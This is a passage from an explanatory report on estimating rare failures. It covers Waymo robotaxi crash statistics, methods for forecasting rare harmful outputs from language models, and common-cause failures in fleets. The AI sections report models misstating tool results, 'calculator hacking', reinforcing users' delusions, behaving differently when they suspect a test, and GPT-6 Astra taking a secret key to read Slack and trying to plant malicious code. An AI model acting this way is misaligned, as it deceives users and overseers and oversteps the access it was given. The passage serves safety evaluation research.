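| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The 95% reduction is based on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Six crashes would still have meant a 90% reduction, so chance alone can't explain the result, though it could shift the exact percentage. The count appears to have stayed at three between March and June while the number expected from human drivers rose from 50 to 58, which raised the reduction from 94% to 95%.

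Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, its cars had none in 67 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had none in 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35. This is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta data do not yet prove that Waymo is safer there.

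The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people often don't report small crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Across all companies, that left 22% of the cases.

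Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study is a preprint, and deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. But its figure for injuries is very close to Waymo's, even though it comes from a different method and is not corrected for crashes that human drivers never reported.

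### The dispute over the comparison

The two analyses differ most in their estimates of how often human drivers have injury crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars work, and Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs. Waymo's benchmark comes closer to estimating what a city would want to know, which is what would happen if people drove those same trips, but it depends more on modelling. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than either San Francisco benchmark, by 90% in the company's analysis and 76% in the IIHS analysis.

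Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes across all five areas would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, so the 95% figure does not depend on it.

Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while the British and Chinese rules call for a comparison with a competent driver. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate but warn that a service is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do. The choice of comparison makes little difference to the serious-crash figure. If careful drivers had 30% fewer serious crashes than average, the expected number would fall from 58 to about 41, and Waymo's three crashes would still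 be 93% fewer.

Robotaxis also drive many miles with nobody inside who could be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how this affects injury rates, using federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Someone was hurt in 66% of the crashes it compared that involved human drivers and 28% of those that involved driverless cars, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo points out that its airbag figures don't depend on whether anyone is aboard and show the same 82% reduction as its injury figures. Removing the driver does prevent injuries, but that benefit gives a regulator little evidence of how well the software drives.

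Empty trips can also add traffic. But at a fifth of the human crash rate, the cars would increase total crashes only if they drove more than five miles for every human mile they replaced.

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, both for its own cars and for the human drivers it compares them with. This avoids arguments about blame and suits a target for total harm. Critics and supporters still want to know the cause, because a car that other drivers keep hitting is a different problem from one that hits them. Insurance claims give indirect evidence, since a liability insurer pays when its customer is responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles were 88% lower than the human benchmark for property damage and 92% lower for injuries. Compared with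 drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

The crash reports support the same conclusion but are less reliable about blame, because the operators write them. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Jang had a language model read the operators' descriptions of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang therefore relied on the recorded contact points, and found that in rear-end crashes driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

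Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, which make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Compared with human drivers, it reduces rear-end injury crashes by 48% and injury crashes at intersections by 96%. If robotaxis brake more abruptly than other drivers expect, they may cause some rear-end crashes without striking anyone. Jang looked for a sign of this and found none, but the test was indirect.

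Koopman's objection that injury figures leave out blocked streets is still valid. Waymo's count includes any crash in which another vehicle hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but not the delay when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine. Delay needs a separate measure, such as blocked emergency calls per thousand rides.

### What the miles can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet with the same rate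 would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The larger mileage of 2026 is more informative but still not decisive. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* found one death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so it probably had between one and three fatal crashes in the 271 million miles. Human drivers would have had six over the same distance at the IIHS rate.

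One fatal crash more or less would change how convincing that difference is. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have at most one fatal crash in that distance about 2% of the time, at most two 6% of the time and at most three 15% of the time. The figure of six may also be too high for the slow streets where Waymo tends to drive. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo probably does cause fewer deaths, given how few serious injuries its cars are involved in, but the number of deaths does not prove it yet. Its cars drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace they would reach the 650 million miles from the earlier example in just under two years. People continue to die in ordinary traffic while a regulator waits for proof.

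Waymo has also used simulation to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Simulation can cover rare situations that the fleet has not encountered, but this result depends on the company's own model of how the other driver would have behaved.

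### Tesla's first miles in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with drivers in the cars. By late July 2026, its cars had driven only 380,000 miles in total without supervision, Electrek reported. Even if none of those miles had ended in a crash, the rule of three would only put Tesla's crash rate below 7.9 per million miles. That limit is more than twice the rate of 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues give for human drivers in Austin. An average human driver has about a one-in-four chance of covering 380,000 miles without such a crash, so a crash-free record would be very weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

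A poor record would be nearly as hard to interpret. Three crashes would put Tesla at 7.9 per million miles, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 23, a range that includes the human rate. Waymo's first results in Austin show how misleading such numbers can be. In the IIHS data, its crash rate there was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026 it had driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

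A fleet as safe as human drivers would have less than a 1% chance of a fatal crash in 380,000 miles, so a single fatal crash in that distance would be strong evidence of danger. A small pilot program can therefore expose a very dangerous system, but completing one without a death is little evidence that a system is safe.

Outsiders can't make this calculation for most companies. Operators must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

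### Why a small fleet's record may not carry over to a large one

Every estimate so far assumes that future miles will resemble those already driven, which is less true when a fleet enters a new operating domain. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas. During 2026 Waymo opened its service to everyone in Houston and Dallas, prepared driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and planned to enter London, Munich and Singapore. Traffic drives on the left in London and Singapore. Teoh and colleagues say that their results may not apply to future locations or to other companies.

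A fleet that drives equally well everywhere would still have a different safety advantage in each city, because human crash rates differ. Waymo's average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 90% below its human benchmark for San Francisco but only 66% below its Phoenix benchmark. A city's safety advantage may therefore be much smaller than the national headline figure.

The record includes little driving in bad weather. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS sample happened on wet roads, and the cars will face snow in Denver. The comparison also leaves out freeways. The Arizona Daily Star reported that Waymo paused its freeway rides in Phoenix and elsewhere in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although none had crashed at one in Phoenix. Quartz (2026) notes a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped.

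Insurers face the same difficulty when they price cover for a new city. Actuaries often use *credibility weighting*, which blends a customer's short local record with a longer record from elsewhere and gives the local one more weight as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies this method to robotaxis entering a new operating domain. A regulator could similarly treat Waymo's 271 million miles as a reason to expect good results in Denver without counting them as miles driven there.

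The vehicles also change. In July 2026 Waymo began testing its sixth-generation driving system in a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. A different body, braking system and sensor arrangement can cause failures that the older cars never had.

Software changes are the hardest to account for because they happen while the miles are being counted. Waymo pools the miles driven by every version it has released. It argues that recent versions make up most of the total because the fleet has grown fast, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and that it tests each version before release. Research on other car safety systems also pools data from different versions and even different manufacturers.

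However, pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose a new version had serious crashes as often as human drivers, nearly 20 times Waymo's present rate. In a month at the pace of spring 2026, the fleet would drive about 17 million miles and have three or four serious crashes, but the pooled record would still be 89% better than human drivers' record. Someone who looked only at the latest month would notice the change, but if that month had passed without a serious crash, the miles would barely be enough to show that the version was better than a human driver. Showing that one version was no deadlier than American drivers would take more than a year without a death at the same pace, and Waymo changes its software more often than that, sometimes through a recall. The regulator therefore has to rely partly on tests showing that each new version drives at least as well as the old one.

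With five times as many cars, Waymo would drive the necessary miles in about three months, but a bad version would also reach five times as many people each week before anyone knew it was bad.

Mileage is least useful for estimating the rate of failures that hit the whole fleet at once. The rule of three treats each mile as a separate trial, but a faulty update reaches thousands of cars together, so it is closer to a single trial. If a company has run its fleet for a year without a fleet-wide failure, the rule gives only an upper bound of three such failures a year, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 20,000.

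## Estimating rare failures of an AI model before release

AI developers also have to estimate rare failures from limited tests, and their tests cover a far smaller share of eventual use than those of robotaxi companies. Safety tests of a language model usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while the most popular models answer billions a day. By the rule of three, a model that passes 3,000 test queries without a failure could still fail as often as once in 1,000 queries. At a billion queries a day, that would mean a million daily failures.

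*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a harder case, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chat model likely to help with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, but users would send about a hundred of them in ten billion prompts.

A tester can ask a language model the same question 10,000 times and get different answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Car testers can't repeat the same moment of real traffic in this way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test five small open models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, built from the most likely word at each step, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With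 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. For the most cautious of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a model's answer to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 answers to a query contain instructions for making a poison gas, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to define three measures of the risk from a release. The table applies them to two imaginary releases of 10,000 queries each. In release A, one query has an elicitation probability of 60% and the rest have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each. In release B, every query has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

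| Measure | Definition | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among the queries | 60% | 0.001% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, here 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once | 64% | 9.5% |

Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when queries have different elicitation probabilities. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of the i-th query. Release B shows why a developer needs this measure as well as the other two. No single query in it is dangerous, but a bad answer would be almost certain with a million queries of the same kind instead of 10,000.

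### Fitting a line to the ten worst test queries

The three measures often depend mainly on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to include the worst that millions of users will send. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad those will be from the pattern among the worst queries in the test. They rely on *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Their method has five steps:

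1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, so it shows how close a query comes to eliciting the behaviour even if the model has never misbehaved in the test.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
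4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity.
5. Extend the line to the size of the release. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that one query in 100,000 would reach, and convert it back into a probability.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in 100 million, and the highest is one in a million. With natural logarithms, their scores are −2.91 and −2.63. Each tenfold increase in rarity therefore raises the score by about 0.29, and the developer can extrapolate to rarer queries at that rate.

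| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (within the test) | −2.91 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (the whole test) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.34 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | −1.76 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 billion | −0.90 | 1 in 12 |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 queries once, it would almost certainly see no failures. But the line implies that the worst of a billion queries would produce the behaviour about once in every 12 attempts.

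The forecast is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the highest elicitation probability had been one in 100,000 and the ten scores had still fallen on a line, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been one in 90 instead of one in 2,400.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests about each of ten chemical and nine biological substances. The researchers calculated how likely four Claude models were to answer with one specific sentence of harmful instructions. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

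The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because a developer might release a model based on one. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were much larger than a factor of ten.

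Forecasts of how often a behaviour occurs were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Two further experiments came closer to real misbehaviour. In one, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term from the instructions, instead of one exact sentence. Forecasts of whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business writes for its chatbot, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by five percentage points on average. Multiple-choice answers may poorly predict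 how a model acts when it has real tools.

None of these forecasts covered more than 900 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues argue that this is only a little further along a logarithmic scale, but they could not check forecasts at that scale because measuring the actual results for a billion queries would cost too much.

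The method can fail over much shorter extrapolations. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to prompts labeled "toxic" in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 others.

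They attribute such errors partly to rare kinds of input. If one query in 300 is an attack of an unusual type, a test of 44 queries will probably contain none, while a release of 900 will probably contain several. The line then describes only the ordinary queries. The tests by Jones and colleagues probably contained few such unusual inputs, because all the requests about a substance came from the same instruction to the same model.

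Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst cases fall on the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. But when they left out a safeguard, training improved the forecast while raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%. Developers using this method would have to check that the model was becoming safer as well as easier to forecast.

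### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

Estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful answer, can require many samples. If the probability is one in 10,000, a tester who collects 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this sampling by calculating the chance of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. That calculation leaves out the countless other ways to phrase dangerous instructions.

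Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by using *importance sampling*. They shift the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, which produces an unsafe version that gives such answers often. For each harmful answer, they calculate how many times more likely the unsafe version was to write it than the original was, and divide the answer's weight by that number. For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and each of these was 5,000 times more likely to come from that version, the original model's elicitation probability is 0.5 divided by 5,000, or one in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

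Researchers used these estimates, which take less compute, to study the effect of small changes in wording. Another model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get past refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of eliciting a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was below one in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording. Testing only one version of each request can therefore miss most of the risk.

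Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. This is much easier than forecasting failures after a release, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one and contained rewordings of the same original requests. Their method covers single answers by models that do not reason before answering. It also requires access to the model's weights, which developers have and outside auditors usually lack.

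Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only ordinary access to a model. They send it random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, vary them and repeat. If each round keeps the top tenth, an answer that appears only after three rounds has a probability of about one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. Because a formula generates the prompts, the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often real users would see the behaviour.

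### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has taken a different approach and draws its test queries from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
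2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another AI model count how often each known kind occurs, and use that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, count again in the same way in real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. It covered the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers made their forecasts for the first two models after release. For GPT-5.4, they revised the forecasts after release but finalised them before looking at the outcomes.

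The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had mishandled. In 13 cases the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

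Simulating deployment was less clearly useful for predicting exact rates. Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Part of that correlation exists because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others, so assuming that the rates would not change would probably also have scored well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

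The table shows some of its successes and failures for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact something its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
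| Encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the forecast predicted a fall when the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, since they generated the replies with different software from the one that serves users. To separate this problem from changes in what users asked, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Without the software differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

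Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. The researchers knew of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period, so the audit has passed only one test of this kind.

Models seem to behave more naturally in a replay than in an ordinary test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make the results too reassuring.

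Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method using public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With the WildChat data, they also identified the better of two models about 64% of the time.

### A low rate across a billion users

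In the last row of the table, GPT-5.4 reinforced a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 19,000. Someone who checked 1,000 replies would have a 95% chance of finding none. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users received just one reply a week, about 62,000 replies a week would reinforce such beliefs at this rate. The forecast of 3.1 per 100,000 would have implied 37,000. It was too low by a factor of 1.7, close to the method's median error, and would have underestimated the total by 25,000 replies a week.

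The true total could be higher or lower. Many people receive far more than one reply a week. But the rate comes only from GPT-5.4's "Thinking" version and from users who let OpenAI use their conversations, and it excludes business accounts. The AI grader's mistakes also matter a great deal at rates this low. If it wrongly flagged two harmless replies in every 100,000, more than a third of the 5.2 would be false alarms.

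The rate also does not measure how many people are affected. The 62,000 replies could go to 62,000 people once each, or to 6,200 people ten times each. The second case might well be worse, because a person in a delusional state would have the delusion confirmed repeatedly. A developer would have to count affected users as well as replies to tell the two cases apart.

### New uses, adaptive attackers and long agent tasks

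Both methods assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries between test and release. OpenAI's replay contains only what people asked the old model, so it includes few requests for things only the new model can do. It also can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

A model can misbehave in rare situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave the model simulated hacking challenges where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went beyond its task, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an outside software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute could not tell how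 much of this behaviour arose because the model suspected that the setting was fake.

Attackers pose a different problem because they respond to what the model does. An attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request, and the rewording experiments suggest that rewording alone can raise the chance of success by several orders of magnitude. Attackers can also repeat the same query until an attempt succeeds. Jones and colleagues did not model attackers who adapt, and a replay generates one reply to a fixed conversation, so it doesn't show what the user would have tried next. OpenAI therefore also tests its models against automated attackers that change tactics over several messages. A model passes only if none of a set number of attempts gets unsafe help. This measures how well a model resists attack, but not how often attacks will succeed in use.

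Long tasks by AI agents are the hardest to forecast. An agent may call hundreds of tools, and letting an unreleased model repeat a task on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them (0.063%), compared with 73 (0.135%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

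The monitor gave neither model a flag at the highest severity, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, that puts the rate for each model below about one in 18,000 tasks, if the monitor would have recognised such a plan. But the replay covers only the part of each task after the user's final message, so it would miss a problem that Astra developed gradually over a long task. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about risk inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

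## Finding the causes of failure that units share

Test miles and test queries work well for finding failures that happen often and affect units separately. A fault that stops a whole fleet may appear once in several years, and it will already have done harm by the time it appears. To find it sooner, an operator has to examine what the units have in common.

### Why identical units fail together

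On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone in Pendleton, Oregon, when one drone cut the power to its six propellers 217 feet above the ground and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same from 183 feet, according to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Faulty readings from each drone's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, indicated that the drone had landed, so the software shut down the propellers.

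The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", a finding that RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces for one of the two drones. Bloomberg also reported, from NTSB documents, that the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. Rain's role is doubtful because, as FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, but both accounts trace the crashes to the update. The MK30 also lacked a backup sensor that the previous model had carried, so both drones had the same new fault and no backup sensor to protect against it.

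Mechanical parts mostly wear out at different times, because each has its own small flaws and history of use, so a second pump or engine adds a lot of safety. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts these parts with programs, for which the same conclusion does not follow. Programs don't wear out, but any fault in a program is present in every copy from the day of its release, and each copy misbehaves whenever it receives the input that triggers the fault.

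Copies of a program fail at different times only because they meet the condition that triggers the failure at different times. If one robotaxi comes across a confusing road sign on Monday and a second robotaxi does on Thursday, their failures look independent. But an update, a lost signal or a storm can trigger the failure in every car within the same hour.

### What a fleet shares

To find shared causes, engineers can list everything a unit needs to function and mark each item that other units also need. For each marked item, they work out how many units would lose it at the same time and what those units would do without it.

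| What units share | How many can fail at once | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Software and updates | A new release carries one fault into every unit | Which units run which version, and how quickly the old one can return |
| Maps | One wrong entry misleads every car that passes | How many cars would use the entry before a person noticed |
| Network and cloud service | Units lose their connection or obey a faulty server | What a unit does on its own when the connection drops |
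| Suppliers | One bad batch of sensors goes into many units | Which units contain parts from the same batch |
| Operating staff | Calls for help arrive faster than staff can answer | How long the queue grows if one car in ten calls |
| Security vulnerabilities | An attack that works on one unit works on all | Whether a stolen key opens one unit or the whole fleet |
| Outside events | A power cut or flood affects a whole district | Which streets and depots depend on the same supply |

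A list of what the units share has to include the equipment used to recover them. If cars need the mobile network both to drive and to call for help, one outage stops them and cuts them off from the people who would free them. Some shared dependencies are hard to spot. An operator that buys from two suppliers may believe it has a backup when both rent servers in the same data centre.

A shared cause of failure can lie outside the units, in a service they all depend on. In February 2026 a software engineer found that the cloud service behind the ROMO, a robot vacuum cleaner made by the Chinese drone company DJI, did not properly check who was entitled to reach which robot. The flaw potentially exposed about 7,000 robots in 24 countries, as DroneDJ reported in *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). The robots carry cameras, microphones and sensors that map the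 home. According to *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, the flaw allowed strangers to control the robots and to watch and listen live. DJI says it has fixed the flaw, and it promised the engineer $30,000.

Safety testers could have examined all of these robots in a laboratory and found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the server. Since the robots shared that server, DJI could also correct the fault for all of them at once. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that an AI agent could gain control of a whole community's home cameras in the same way.

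An accident affects the whole fleet only if something happens to trigger the same fault in every unit, but an attacker can choose the moment and trigger it in all of them.

### The common-cause share

Engineers who assess backup equipment use a simple measure called the *common-cause share*, or beta factor. It is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a cause that hits all the units together. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 units and each one stops on 1% of days, so that 100 stop on an average day. If a tenth of this risk comes from a shared cause, then:

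- each unit stops for its own reasons on 0.9% of days, which gives about 90 stops a day across the fleet;
- the shared cause strikes on 0.1% of days, or about once in 1,000 days, and stops all 10,000 units.

The average is still 100 a day, since 90 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 100. But about once every 2.7 years, every unit stops on the same day. The table shows the same fleet with other shares.

| Common-cause share | Units stopped on an ordinary day | All 10,000 stop about once in |
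|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | practically never |
| 1% | 99 | 27 years |
| 10% | 90 | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 50 | 200 days |

The fleet in the last row has the highest common-cause share and the fewest stoppages on a typical day. A regulator who looked only at typical days would therefore prefer it, although it stops completely almost twice a year. Even a fleet with a 10% share has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a complete stop, so a good first year is weak evidence that a fleet's common-cause share is low.

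A small common-cause share also removes most of the value of a backup. Suppose a control centre has two identical servers, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If 10% of each server's failures came from a cause that stopped both, they would fail together about once in 27 years. A third identical server would hardly help, because the shared cause would stop it too.

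The measure assumes that a shared cause always affects every unit. In practice, a flood stops only the cars in one city, and a bad batch of sensors stops only the cars that contain it. An operator can therefore calculate a separate share for each group of units that have something in common. Few operators have had enough mass failures to measure these shares, so they will have to estimate them from the design and the experience of similar fleets.

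### Correlation and the effective number of units

Statisticians describe the same problem with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one unit's failure tells them nothing about another's, and 1 if the two always fail together. Let σ² be the variance of one unit's result, which measures how much it varies from day to day, and let every pair of units have the same correlation. The variance of the average over *N* units is:

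σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

If r is 0, the variance is σ²/N, so the average becomes steadier as the fleet grows. This is why a large insurer can predict next year's car crashes better than any driver can predict their own. If r is above 0, the variance falls toward r × σ² as the fleet grows, but never below it.

The *effective number of independent units* expresses the formula as a head count. It is the number of truly independent units whose average would vary as much as the fleet's does:

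N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

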